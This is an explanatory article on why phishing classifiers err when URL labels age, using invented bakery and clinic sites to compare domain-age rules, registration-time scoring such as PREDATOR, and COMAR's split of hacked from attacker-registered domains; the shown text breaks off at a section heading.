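# Phishing classifiers and labels that change over time: compromised old domains and harmless new ones

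## How phishing classifiers are trained, and how their labels go out of date

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted party, such as a bank or delivery firm, to obtain passwords, card details or money. Much of it uses fake web pages. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports of phishing, counted 1,130,292 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Leveraging Metadata to Detect Phishing Where It Spreads* (Erfan, 2026).

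A phishing classifier is a program that takes a web address, and often the page behind it, and estimates how likely the page is to be phishing. Developers usually build one by running a learning algorithm on addresses that someone has already labeled as phishing or legitimate, rather than by writing rules by hand. The algorithm finds patterns that separate the two groups. Each address usually keeps the label it had on the day it was collected, but attackers later break into old sites, owners repair them, and new businesses open sites that no collection contains.

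Two invented sites illustrate the problem. A bakery registered the name rosebakery.example in 2014. On 10 March 2026 an attacker broke into its web server and replaced the customer login page with a copy of a bank's. On 12 March the page appeared on a blocklist, a list of addresses that people or automated systems have reported as malicious. The bakery restored its own login page on 14 April, but the entry stayed on the blocklist until 9 June. A medical clinic registered the second site, hillclinic.example, on 5 March 2026 and has published only opening hours and a booking form there.

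### The parts of a web address

The full address, or URL, of the bakery's login page is `https://orders.rosebakery.example/account/login`. The host name ends in .example, the top-level domain, where a real address would have one such as .com or .org. The bakery registered rosebakery.example, which is called the registered domain. The word "orders" in front of it is a subdomain, and `/account/login` is the path to the page.

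Several parties control these parts. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes how a registry runs each top-level domain and sets its terms, registrars sell names under it, and a registrant (here the bakery) holds the name. The registrant can create subdomains and point them at servers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Whoever can change the files on the server controls what appears at a given path. That was the bakery until 9 March and, from 10 March, the attacker, who controlled the login page but not the domain name.

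This kind of break-in leaves few traces in the domain's records. Erfan points out that the registration may be years old, the site's security certificate still valid and the DNS settings unchanged. A registrar can switch off a domain that an attacker bought for an attack, but switching off rosebakery.example would take the whole bakery offline. Nosyk and colleagues therefore assign the repair of a hacked site to its hosting provider or webmaster.

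MozillaWiki's *Public Suffix List/Uses* defines a registered domain as the public suffix plus one more label. The public suffix is the ending under which people can register names, and it can have one part, as in .com, or two, as in .co.uk. No algorithm can work out where the suffix begins, because each registry sets its own policy, so volunteers maintain a catalogue of these endings called the Public Suffix List.

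The list has a private section for shared-hosting domains, where companies such as GitHub and Google give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust one another. GitHub owns github.io, but each customer decides what appears on their subdomain, so the age and reputation of github.io are almost no help in judging the customer.

### Registration dates

Domain age is the time between a domain's registration and the moment someone judges it. On 12 March the bakery's domain was more than eleven years old and the clinic's was seven days old. The dates come from registration records, which the public queried for decades through a protocol called WHOIS. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), returns the same kind of record in a structured form that software can read reliably. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, made RDAP the definitive source of registration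 data for generic top-level domains such as .com from 28 January 2025 (ICANN, 2025). By that August, monthly RDAP queries had reached 65 billion, compared with 49 billion for WHOIS, according to APNIC's *The current state of RDAP* (2026). No common rule requires country-code registries to adopt RDAP, and about 60% had done so.

Registration dates are often missing, partly because European data-protection law has led to some records being withheld. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) obtained dates from WHOIS and RDAP for only 62.4% of 690,502 phishing domains. They raised the figure to 76.3% with other evidence, such as a name's first appearance in a registry's files or in public logs of security certificates, though a first appearance can be later than the actual registration. A classifier that relies on age therefore needs a way to handle domains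 with no date, and the choice affects its errors.

### The usual training recipe

The phishing half of a training set generally comes from blocklists. PhishTank's volunteers submit suspicious addresses and vote on them. OpenPhish finds them automatically, and APWG compiles reports from its members. Erfan compared the three over a year and found that most addresses on each list did not appear on either of the others within seven days. An address may be missing from a blocklist simply because its contributors never saw it. All blocklists also add addresses only after an attack has begun, so some delay is unavoidable.

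PhishTank's *developer info* lists separate fields in each blocklist record for the address, the time of submission, the time of verification and whether the page is still online. The last field matters because only 56,093 of the 4,239,106 verified phishing addresses in PhishTank's running totals, or about 1.3%, were still online. A developer who copies the addresses and verdicts without the dates has a list of pages that were phishing at some unknown time.

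The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists the popularity rankings Alexa and Tranco as common sources of legitimate examples, and *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) reports that the great majority of phishing research uses similar data. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) instead took the harmless addresses for their dataset from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million users, which better reflect what people actually visit.

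The developer then turns each example into features, the measurable properties the classifier uses. Dalton and colleagues sort them into three families: those of the URL, such as its length; those of the page's HTML, such as its text and links; and those of the host, such as domain age and server location. Host features take time to look up, so many systems that must answer within a few hundred milliseconds leave them out. Training produces a function f(x) that estimates P(y=1|x), the probability that an example with features x is phishing, where the label y is 1 for phishing and 0 for harmless.

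Large training sets often combine several older ones. *AURA* (2026) merges four URL collections, maps every label to 1 or 0 and deletes exact duplicates. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) pools 299,306 addresses from roughly 2015 to 2023. When an address appeared in both source collections, the developers kept the copy from the larger, more recent one. This is a reasonable way to remove duplicates, but it also erases any sign that an address was harmless in one year and phishing in another.

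A training set built this way would probably leave out the clinic's site, which is on no blocklist because nobody has reported it, and is too new and too small for a popularity ranking. Many training sets have few sites like it among their harmless examples. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) drew harmless sites from a ranking of ten million domains. Excluding shared hosting, they found that 91.5% of the harmless domains with a known registration date were more than five years old, while 21.0% of the phishing domains were at most a week old. When they compared only similarly sparse pages, a randomly chosen phishing domain was older than a randomly chosen harmless one in only about 8% of pairs.

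A classifier trained on such data will rely heavily on age. Part of the contrast probably comes from the sampling, since a ranking based on links between sites favours those that have had years to collect links. Even if every training label is correct, the classifier would tend to flag the clinic, a false positive, and pass the bakery's stolen login page, a false negative.

### One address, several labels

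Wrong labels also add errors. The true label y(u,t) is 1 if the complete URL u serves a phishing page at time t and 0 if it does not. For the bakery's login page, it is 1 from 10 March to 13 April and 0 before and after. It is 0 throughout for the clinic and for the bakery's home page, which kept showing bread and prices while the login page was stealing passwords. A dataset that shortens the blocklisted URL to rosebakery.example and marks the whole domain as phishing therefore mislabels the home page from the start.

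The recorded verdict also changes over time and can be written r(u,t) for page u at time t. If absence from the blocklist counts as harmless, r(u,t) for the login page is 1 from 12 March to 8 June and 0 at other times. A snapshot collected at time t₀ stores only y(u) = r(u,t₀), so the stored label stays the same when the page changes.

The table takes a snapshot in each period and compares its label with the truth on the same day.

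| Snapshot taken (2026) | Address | True label | Stored label | Error a classifier would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 March | Bakery login page | 0 | 0 | None |
| 10–11 March | Bakery login page | 1 | 0 | False negative |
| 12 March–13 April | Bakery login page | 1 | 1 | None on the day |
| 14 April–8 June | Bakery login page | 0 | 1 | False positive |
| From 9 June | Bakery login page | 0 | 0 | None |
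| 5 March–3 April | Clinic home page | 0 | Usually none; 1 if the developer treats every domain under 30 days old as phishing | False positive |

The blocklist mislabels the bakery for 58 days, two before it detects the attack and 56 after the repair. A snapshot can stay wrong for longer. If a developer collects the data on 20 March, the label is correct that day but becomes wrong on 14 April, and it stays wrong for as long as anyone trains on the file, because the delisting in June doesn't update it. Label ageing is this tendency for y(u) to become more likely to differ from y(u,t) as t moves away from t₀. The dates are invented, and real blocklists and owners act at different speeds, so the example doesn't show how common each error is.

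A label can also be wrong if the page's features were collected on a different day. If a developer takes the bakery's blocklist entry of 12 March but downloads the page on 20 April, the training set will contain the bakery's own login page, labelled phishing. Dalton and colleagues warn that this is especially likely with pages on hacked sites, since owners and hosts often replace the phishing content with a harmless page or a takedown notice before a researcher's software visits.

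They also ran the cleaning procedure they had built for their own dataset on two older ones. It rejected 65.5% of the phishing examples in one and 43.8% in the other. Those rates include duplicates and missing files, so they overstate the share of wrong labels. But in the worse dataset, the procedure rejected 12,715 of 27,280 supposed phishing pages because of their titles, typically something like "404 Not Found". To avoid this problem, the team downloaded pages within minutes of each report, and the procedure rejected under 1% of the phishing examples in their dataset.

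Çolhak and colleagues go further towards y(u,t) by using individual scans as their data. Each scan records one URL at one moment, with the page, a screenshot and the registration and network records that their software could obtain. They do not regard the harmless half of the data as proven harmless, since the checking services could have missed a phishing page that was too new. Even a perfectly dated scan can still be ambiguous, because attackers sometimes show one page to victims and another to automated visitors. The correct label then depends on who is looking as well as when.

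### State changes, label revisions and concept drift

Three different events that can make a classifier wrong are easily confused. One is a state change, which is a change in y(u,t), what the address actually serves. The bakery's login page changed state on 10 March and again on 14 April. Another is a label revision, which is a change in r(u,t), the verdict on record. The page's label was revised on 12 March and 9 June. The bakery's website did not change on 9 June, so a researcher who treated blocklist removals as repair dates would have overestimated the attack's length by eight weeks.

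Concept drift concerns a whole population of addresses. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it as P_t(x,y) ≠ P_{t+w}(x,y), meaning that the joint distribution of features x and labels y changes over an interval w. Because P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x), this can happen when the mix of features changes or when the same features come to imply a different label. The overall share of phishing, P(y), can also change. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malicious software, names each of these changes and notes that security researchers commonly call all of them concept drift, since a finite sample seldom lets anyone separate them.

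A change in P(x) is called covariate shift. Suppose thousands of legitimate shops move to a cheap new top-level domain. The classifier now receives many addresses unlike those it was trained on, although an address with a given set of features is still as likely to be phishing as before.

A change in P(y) is called label shift. It happens, for example, when a wave of fake delivery notices raises phishing from one visited page in 1,000 to one in 200. Label shift changes how many alarms are false. If π is the share of pages that are phishing, R is the fraction of phishing pages that the classifier catches and F is the fraction of harmless pages that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). With R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, about 99% of alarms are correct when half of all pages are phishing, and about 8% when one in 1,000 is. A balanced training set and ordinary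 browsing differ in the same way. In tests by Dalton and colleagues, the best model was set to catch 90% of phishing, and 97% of its alarms were correct when phishing made up 24% of the data, compared with 9% when it made up 0.05%.

A change in P(y|x), where the same features come to indicate a different label, is called concept shift, or concept drift in the strict sense. Valid security certificates are a plausible example. A classifier that learned to treat a certificate as a sign of safety would fail once attackers routinely obtained them, and Çolhak and colleagues recorded certificate data for 95.4% of their phishing scans, compared with 98.6% of the harmless ones. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift from drift that accumulates in small steps, and notes that an old pattern can return, as a seasonal tax scam might.

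The break-in at the bakery is a state change, and on its own it is not concept drift. Suppose one in every 1,000 pages on old domains is phishing in both January and June, but the phishing pages in June are different ones. Thousands of addresses have changed state, but P(y|x) for old domains is the same. Retraining on newer data would not help a classifier that uses only the URL and the domain's age, because the bakery's login page has practically the same features on 9 March and 10 March but opposite labels. A classifier that uses the page's content might catch the fake bank login without retraining, because the content has changed. If attackers compromised many more old sites and the proportion rose to one in 200, that would be concept drift, and newer training data would help. It is a separate question how much of the decay that researchers report comes from this kind of drift and how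 much comes from tests that mix past and future data.

Defenders have taken four approaches to labels that change over time. Some judge a site mainly by its domain's age and history, because they think most attackers cannot easily acquire a domain with a long, clean record. Others would first establish who controls the domain, so that they can treat a hacked business, a customer of a shared host and an attacker's own purchase differently. A third approach is to judge the page at the moment of the visit and give little weight to earlier records of the address. The fourth is to keep a trained model but update it continually, forecast which harmless sites attackers are likely to take over, and let the model abstain when the evidence is too weak for a verdict.

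## The case for judging a domain by its age and history

The oldest of the four approaches is based on the economics of phishing. Once a domain appears on a blocklist, internet providers and mail services can block traffic to it, and registrars or registries can switch it off. Nosyk and colleagues explain that attackers therefore need a constant supply of names that they expect to use once. New names are easy to get. Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains*, a 2019 article from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the usual fee at under $10 a year, and the company Freenom gave names away under .tk and four other country codes. A domain with a clean ten-year record is much harder to get. People who hold this view are therefore suspicious of new domains and more willing to trust those with a long record.

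An attacker could buy domains in advance and let them age, but the older they need to be, the more the attacker has to keep in reserve. Someone who uses one domain a day needs about 32 in reserve for each to be 32 days old when used, and about 365 for each to be a year old. At $10 each, the larger reserve costs $3,650, which a well-funded group could afford. The risk of detection is probably a bigger deterrent, because hundreds of purchases by one buyer can leave a pattern in the registration records, and a defender who spots it can block all the domains at once.

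Registration evidence is also available early, because the registry records a domain's creation date before the domain has a website. The registrant cannot backdate this record, and a defender can look it up without contacting the attacker's server. Some other checks contact the server, and *A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (2018) warns that this may alert the attacker. The creation date is also the same for everyone who looks it up, whereas a site can show different pages to different visitors.

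### Age as a fixed rule and as a learned feature

*CANTINA* (Zhang, Hong and Cranor, 2007) describes a browser extension that combines eight checks on a page. Each check returns +1 for legitimate or −1 for phishing. The age check returns +1 if the domain was registered more than 12 months ago and −1 otherwise, including when WHOIS has no record of the domain.

To decide how much each vote should count, the team ran every check on 100 phishing pages and 100 legitimate ones. They defined a check's effect as the percentage of phishing pages it caught minus the percentage of legitimate pages it wrongly flagged. Each check's weight is its effect divided by the sum of all the effects. The age rule caught 87% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 30% of the legitimate ones, so its effect was 57 and its weight 57/317, or 0.18. Two checks had more weight. One looked for forms that ask for personal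 data (0.21). The other searched Google for the page's five most distinctive words plus the domain name, and looked for the domain among the top 30 results (0.28). The extension adds up the weighted votes and treats a page as legitimate if the total is above zero.

The form check would vote against the bakery's stolen login page, and the search check presumably would too, for a total of 0.49 against. If the copied bank is not one of the nine brands whose logos the extension stores, the remaining checks vote in favour, for a total of 0.51, and the page passes with a score of +0.02. The identical page on a month-old domain would score −0.34 and fail, so the age vote alone decides the outcome.

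The clinic has the opposite problem. Until Google indexes its site, the age, search and form checks all count against it, and it also scores −0.34. Once the site appears in search results, its score rises to +0.22 and it passes, although its domain is still new.

In a separate test on 100 phishing and 100 legitimate pages, the full combination caught 89% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged one legitimate page. The search check alone caught 97% and wrongly flagged six legitimate pages. The one remaining false positive had a relatively new domain, a form asking for personal data and many dots in its address. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the age rule does not account for hacked sites or for phishing pages on otherwise legitimate hosts.

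The rule for missing records would cause more trouble today because registration dates are often unavailable for legitimate sites too. A vote of −1 for every missing date would penalise some businesses for their registry's disclosure policy.

Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2015) applied fixed rules of this kind to a whole training set, *Phishing Websites Dataset*, which the machine-learning repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes. One rule marks a domain as suspicious if it is less than six months old. Another marks it as suspicious if its registration expires within a year, on the assumption that honest owners pay for several years in advance. A bakery that renews its domain one year at a time would fail the second rule even after a decade in business.

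The dataset stores only the outcome of each rule, not the dates. A model trained on it can learn how much weight to give the six-month rule, but not whether a cutoff of three months or two years would have worked better.

A classifier can instead take the dates as input and learn how much weight to give them. *Learning to Detect Malicious URLs* (Ma, 2010) reprints 2009 work by Ma, Saul, Savage and Voelker that used this approach. Their features included the dates of registration, last update and expiry, along with the registrar and many properties of the URL and its server. One of their methods was logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an address is malicious as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the features and the algorithm chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the labeled examples. A feature with a positive weight raises the estimate, and one with a negative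 weight lowers it. The team compared nine sets of features on four collections of URLs and found that using more features generally improved accuracy. Such a model can still classify a new domain as benign if enough of the other evidence favours it.

### Scoring a domain on the day someone registers it

Every domain is zero days old when it is registered, so age cannot separate good registrations from bad ones then. *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) uses other evidence from the registration. It is based on the observation that attackers buy many domains and therefore buy them in unusual ways.

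The Domains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) reports that the system has 22 features, which *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) sorts into three groups. Domain profile features describe the registration on its own, for example whether the name looks random or contains digits. Registration history features cover any previous registration of the name, such as one that a former owner let lapse. Batch correlation features compare the registration with others made at about the same time, so they help identify someone who buys hundreds of names together, many of them slight variations on one another. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) gives the example of a buyer who switches "home" and "homes" or changes the order of the words.

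Hao and colleagues tested PREDATOR on five months of registrations under .com and .net. It detected 70% of the malicious domains, typically days or weeks before existing blocklists listed them, and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others. They counted a domain as malicious if it was later blocklisted, so a malicious domain that never appeared on a blocklist would count as legitimate. The test covered spam and malware as well as phishing.

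These rates would be good enough for a registrar to act on. Princeton University puts the number of new domains at more than 80,000 a day. Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* reports that 2.5% of 824,121 new .eu registrations ended up on blocklists, which is a rough guide to the share that are malicious. If the same share held for the 80,000, about 2,000 would be malicious. PREDATOR would flag 1,400 of them and miss 600. It would also flag about 273 harmless domains, so roughly 84% of its alarms would be correct.

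The clinic would probably pass, since its owner bought one ordinary name. This is an important advantage over an age rule, which treats the clinic and a bulk buyer's 300th name alike. The bakery's domain would also have correctly passed in 2014, but a score fixed at registration can't account for a break-in twelve years later.

More recent evidence also suggests that attackers buy domains in bulk, though less strongly for phishing than for other abuse. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, by Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, groups millions of recent registration records by creation time, registrar and name server. Slides from a 2025 meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators, report that 60% of newly registered malicious domains belonged to such batches. The share was highest for spam, at 63.1%, and lowest for phishing, though still above 40%. More than half of the phishing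 domains may therefore lack the signal PREDATOR depends on most, and its detection rate for phishing alone could be below 70%.

Several European registries have adopted systems of this kind. *Premadoma* (2019) describes one that registries can use to predict malicious intent before a domain becomes operational. By 2023, the .eu registry was using it, while .nl used RegCheck and .uk used NameWatch, according to the DNS Abuse Institute (2023). The institute stresses that registries can choose how to respond to a detection, whether by doing nothing, asking questions or deleting the domain.

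### Blocking or delaying new domains

A company that cannot score registrations can block new domains instead. Unit 42 recommends blocking a domain for 32 days after its registration or a change of owner. The change of owner matters because registrars sometimes auction expired domains. A domain sold this way keeps its original registration date, so it looks much older than its new use.

One of the article's cases shows how the policy is meant to work. An attacker registered a domain for a fake Netflix page on 4 July 2019. Unit 42 first saw traffic to it on 6 July, and the page stayed active until 17 July. A 32-day block would have covered the entire attack without anyone needing to recognise the page as a fake. The page also used a puzzle to keep automated visitors away from its login form, which would have hindered a tool that needed to read it.

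Unit 42 says its analysis found that 32 days was the best window, but the article does not show how other windows performed. Unit 42 also supports its advice by comparing new domains, of which 1.27% were malicious, with the 10,000 most popular sites, of which 0.07% were. Popular sites are unusual in more ways than age, so the gap overstates the effect of age alone. Palo Alto Networks also sells the filter it recommends for blocking new domains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Should Companies Block Newly Registered Domains?* reports that cautious companies had previously blocked or watched new domains for a few hours to a week.

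Paul Vixie, a pioneer of the domain name system who was then running the security company Farsight, wanted a shorter delay that would apply to everyone. Dark Reading's *'Short, Brutal Lives'* describes his proposal to hold every new domain in a "penalty box" for a cooling-off period of a few minutes to a week. He based his case on how quickly bad domains come and go. In a 2018 study of 23.8 million new domains, his team found that 9.3% died within seven days, and that half of these lasted no more than four hours and 16 minutes.

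The effect of a cooling-off period depends on who imposes it. If a registry does, nobody can use the domain in the meantime, and the registry can check the buyer for links to known spammers. An attacker with no such links would only have to wait. If a company imposes the delay on its own network, the domain still works for everyone else, and the company benefits if their visits lead to the domain being blocklisted before the delay ends. That benefit would shrink if every network did the same, because there would be fewer early victims to report attacks.

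### What an age rule does to 100,000 visits

Bayes' theorem shows why few defenders now use age on its own. COMAR, a classifier that separates hacked domains from those that attackers bought, came with published shares implying that about 0.76 × 0.84 = 64% of phishing domains are both maliciously registered and under a year old. Suppose, for illustration, that one visited address in 1,000 is phishing, that 10% of harmless addresses are on domains under a year old, and that the shares for domains also hold for visits. The probability that an address on a young domain is phishing is then

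P(phishing | young) = (0.64 × 0.001) / (0.64 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0064.

In 100,000 visits, 100 addresses are phishing and 99,900 are harmless. A rule that flags every domain under a year old catches at least 64 of the 100, and somewhat more if some of the hacked domains are also young. It also flags 9,990 harmless addresses. A flagged address is about six times as likely to be phishing as an average one, but phishing is so rare that more than 99% of the alarms are false. Even if the rule caught all 100, just under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

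A shorter window helps. If harmless visits to young domains were spread evenly over the first year, about 192 of the 9,990 would fall in the first week. Based on the share of week-old phishing domains in Çolhak and colleagues' data, a one-week block would then catch about 21 phishing addresses and raise about 192 false alarms. There could be fewer false alarms, because new sites usually take time to attract visitors.

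Adding other evidence helps more. PREDATOR's 70% detection rate and 0.35% false positive rate are for newly registered domains, so one can apply them to the young addresses in the example. About 45 of the 64 phishing addresses and only 35 of the 9,990 harmless ones remain flagged. The table compares these results with CANTINA's by applying every test's rates to the same 100,000 visits.

| Rule | Phishing caught, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms correct |
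|---|---|---|---|
| CANTINA's age check alone | 87 | 29,970 | 0.3% |
| Domain under a year old | at least 64 | 9,990 | 0.6% |
| CANTINA's eight checks together | 89 | 999 | 8% |
| Domain at most a week old | 21 | 192 | 10% |
| Under a year old and flagged by PREDATOR | 45 | 35 | 56% |

The rates come from different tests and years, so small differences between rows mean little. CANTINA's 1% false-positive rate, for example, comes from a single legitimate page flagged as phishing. The large differences are more informative. Combining age with registration history removes nearly all false alarms but misses more than half of the phishing, including most attacks from hacked sites.

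Modern detectors generally use age as one feature among many. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) uses a classifier for scam websites, such as fake shops and cryptocurrency schemes, to judge the results of a system that searches for them. The classifier has 103 features, including the domain's age and the time until its registration expires. The others cover the domain's popularity, DNS settings, name and page content. The best version had a precision of 0.983 (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.965 (the share of scam sites that it caught).

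These figures are for all 103 features together, and for scam sites rather than phishing pages. Paudel and Stringhini took their harmless examples from businesses listed on the review site Trustpilot rather than from popularity rankings. But each business needed at least 25 verified reviews from the previous 12 months, so a clinic that opened last week would not qualify. The test therefore shows little about how the classifier would treat the newest honest sites.

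People who favour age-based blocking accept errors of this kind because they consider a missed attack far worse than a false alarm. Blocking is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than all the false alarms raised for each attack caught. In the example, there are about 156 false alarms per attack caught under the one-year rule, about 9 under the one-week rule, and fewer than 1 when age is combined with PREDATOR. A company might reasonably judge that a stolen staff password does more harm than nine delayed visits to new websites, and Unit 42 argues that the risk from new domains is "much greater" than the harm from false positives. The judgement is harder for a public browser or mail service, because much of the harm falls on site owners who had no say in the policy. If such a service blocked new domains for 32 days, the clinic would, until about 6 April, lose patients who use it.

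The false alarms end on their own, since every harmless new domain eventually becomes old enough to pass. Defenders can also take milder steps than blocking. Unit 42 advises companies that allow new domains to at least set up alerts for them, and Nick Feamster, one of PREDATOR's developers, suggested that a registrar could wait and investigate before completing a suspicious sale.

Waiting doesn't help against attacks from hacked sites, because an age rule rates the bakery's domain as safer the older it gets. Hao and colleagues present PREDATOR as a complement to systems that monitor how people use a domain after its registration. A defender who relies on age needs such a system to catch the phishing page on the bakery's site.

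## The case for first establishing who controls the domain

After someone finds the fake login page on the bakery's site, the bakery needs to clean the site. If the attacker had bought the domain, a registrar could switch it off, and if the page were on shared hosting, the provider could close that one customer's site. Listing all three as "malicious domains" on a blocklist hides these differences, so people who take the second approach would establish who controls a domain before they label it or choose a remedy.

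The address often contains clues about who controls the domain. *Classification of compromised versus maliciously registered domains*, the website of the Franco-Dutch research project COMAR, gives two real examples. Attackers broke into studentflats.gr, a legitimate site, and hid a fake bank login several folders deep in its WordPress installation. Other attackers registered continue-details.com and put a fake PayPal page at `paypal.com.login.continue-details.com`. An attacker who owns the domain can put the imitated company's name at the front of the address, whereas someone who has only broken into a web server can usually add files but not subdomains, so the name tends to appear in the path.

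### What each case requires

Registrars and registries can only stop a domain name from resolving, which would cut off the bakery's email as well as its website. In *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations*, Graeme Bunton of the DNS Abuse Institute advises registrars to suspend a domain registered by an attacker, let the registrant dispute the suspension, and check the same account for similar domains. If the site was hacked, the registrar should instead notify the owner and, if possible, the web host. If the page may cause substantial harm or the owner does not respond, Bunton would allow a reasonable time for repairs, typically 72 hours, and then suspend the domain.

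The correct label would therefore have given the bakery only limited protection. If the 72 hours had started with the blocklist entry on 12 March, they would have ended on 15 March, a month before the bakery restored its page.

Responsibility also depends on who runs the server. In *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a technical report for the European Commission, Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) recommend contacting the operator of a hacked site first, then the registrant and the hosting company. If the customer manages the server alone, only the customer can properly repair it. On managed hosting, the company maintains the software and is better placed to act. When the domain is the attacker's own, both the host and the registrar should act, because removing only the page or only the domain name leaves part of the attacker's infrastructure in place.

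### How COMAR separates hacked domains from attackers' domains

A large hosting provider may receive hundreds of abuse reports a day, too many to investigate by hand. *COMAR* (2020), by Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues, describes a classifier that sorts reported domains automatically. It collects new URLs from APWG, OpenPhish and PhishTank, and from URLhaus, which lists pages that distribute malware. It discards URLs that contain an IP address instead of a domain name, and uses the private section of the Public Suffix List to remove shared hosting. For each remaining URL, it downloads the domain's home page, follows the links there, and looks up DNS, certificate and registration data.

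The system then calculates 38 features, which fall into seven groups.

| Group | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the address | 9 | Brand names, words such as "support", hyphens, digits and subdomains; brand names or dots in the path |
| Home page | 9 | Length, software used, known vulnerabilities, internal and external links, match between the domain name and the text, missing or default pages, redirection |
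| Past DNS lookups | 6 | Time since the first recorded lookup, and the number of lookups of five types |
| Current DNS settings | 2 | A rule against forged email, and whether the domain runs its own name server |
| Registration and top-level domain | 3 | Domain age, and the price and abuse rate of the top-level domain |
| Popularity | 6 | Bing results, presence in four website rankings, and copies in the Internet Archive |
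| Security certificate | 3 | Presence, validity and price |

COMAR uses these features to detect whether someone has put work into the rest of the site, since attackers seldom build a full website around a fake login. None of the features describes the content of the phishing page, which helped in one case where the attacker had put that page behind a puzzle for human visitors. Google Safe Browsing twice rated the address as safe, but COMAR correctly classified the domain as compromised.

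To obtain training labels, the team visited home pages by hand and returned ten days later. One domain, registered in 2017, at first showed only a database error, which could have meant a damaged business site or an attacker's placeholder. On the second visit the site was working again, so the team labeled it compromised. They also labeled and removed shared hosting that the automatic filter had missed and addresses that a blocklist had included by mistake. This left 1,321 domains from phishing blocklists, 58% maliciously registered and 42% compromised. A second set contained 1,008 domains from URLhaus.

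The researchers tried logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Logistic regression classified 96.5% of the phishing domains correctly, and the random forest 97%. The published rates for logistic regression imply that it mistook about 28 of the 555 hacked domains for attackers' domains, and about 19 of the 766 attackers' domains for hacked ones. A registrar that automatically suspended domains based on these classifications would have taken about 28 legitimate sites offline.

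Maroofi and colleagues compared COMAR with a simpler rule adapted from a 2016 APWG survey. The rule treats a domain as maliciously registered if it appears on a blocklist within three months of registration or has a famous brand in its name. It was 85% accurate, but it mistook 27% of the attackers' domains for hacked ones because attackers had held some unbranded names for longer than three months. The rule can also mistake a new business's hacked domain for one registered by an attacker. The team collected 18,810 hacked domains, largely from the hackers' own posts, and found that attackers had broken into 12% of them within three months of registration.

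Domain age has less influence in COMAR. In the logistic regression for phishing, the strongest sign of a hacked site was the number of working internal links, with a weight of 1.88. The number of technologies on the site (1.28) and the number of Bing results (1.26) came next, and domain age ranked eighth (0.49). Removing the home-page features raised the error rate to as much as 16%, but removing the records of past DNS lookups, which can be hard to obtain, had almost no effect.

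The reliance on home pages also makes the 97% harder to interpret. The people who labeled the domains looked mainly at the home page, and the model learned mainly from the same evidence, so some of the agreement may reflect this shared method rather than success in identifying who controlled each domain. Asking a sample of owners would be a more independent check. The data also left out addresses that had stopped working before the software reached them, so COMAR may do worse on sites that disappear quickly.

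Two of the remaining errors involve a misleading history or home page. In one, an attacker had replaced the home page of a hacked site with a few meaningless letters. COMAR found almost no content and gave the domain a 67.1% probability of being maliciously registered. Maroofi and colleagues consider such cases rare because most attackers leave the home page alone to avoid alerting the owner.

The other problem arises when a legitimate owner lets a domain expire and an attacker registers it. Old DNS records and certificates can then make the domain look like it belongs to an established business. COMAR correctly classified six of the seven such domains in the phishing and malware data, but seven cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. Because control of a domain can change, a label such as "compromised" needs a date, just as "phishing" does.

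### When registration data are missing

When COMAR has no registration date for a domain, it uses the earliest of three other dates: those of the first copy in the Internet Archive, the oldest matching security certificate, and the first matching DNS lookup. Maroofi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 domains whose registration dates they knew. The estimate was within a year of the true date for about 67% of them, compared with less than 30% when they used an average date instead.

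The method is designed never to estimate a registration date earlier than the real one. Its errors therefore make domains look younger than they are, which slightly increases the chance that COMAR will mistake a hacked business's domain for an attacker's.

*Operational Domain Name Classification* (Bayer, Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to COMAR that instead uses a separate model for each set of missing features. If a domain has no registration data, the system uses a model trained without it and does not have to fill in the missing values. With n groups of features, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one group is available, so four groups would require at most 15 models and ten could require 1,023.

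The successor also generates its training labels automatically from public registration data. This makes it practical to retrain on recent attacks, whereas hand-labeling 1,321 domains with two visits each takes weeks. Registration data can help identify abusive domains because a registry that deactivates one changes its public status to "hold". But registrars sometimes suspend hacked sites by mistake, and a model trained on labels that depend on suspensions will learn to repeat those mistakes.

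The national registries SIDN (.nl) and AFNIC (.fr) have put the successor into use. SIDN's research arm, SIDN Labs (2022), reported that automatic classification had made incident handling more efficient and effective at both. This is the registries' own assessment of a project they funded, but it shows that the distinction is useful to people who respond to reports.

Other researchers still handle missing dates more crudely. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers 1,520,050 domains that at least five security tools flagged and that first appeared in the data between January and May 2026. About 10.1% had no usable creation date, and for those the study used only the Tranco popularity ranking to identify compromised domains. A neighbourhood bakery's site is unlikely to be among the million most popular, so if it were compromised, this method would probably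 treat its domain as one an attacker had registered.

### Separating shared hosting first

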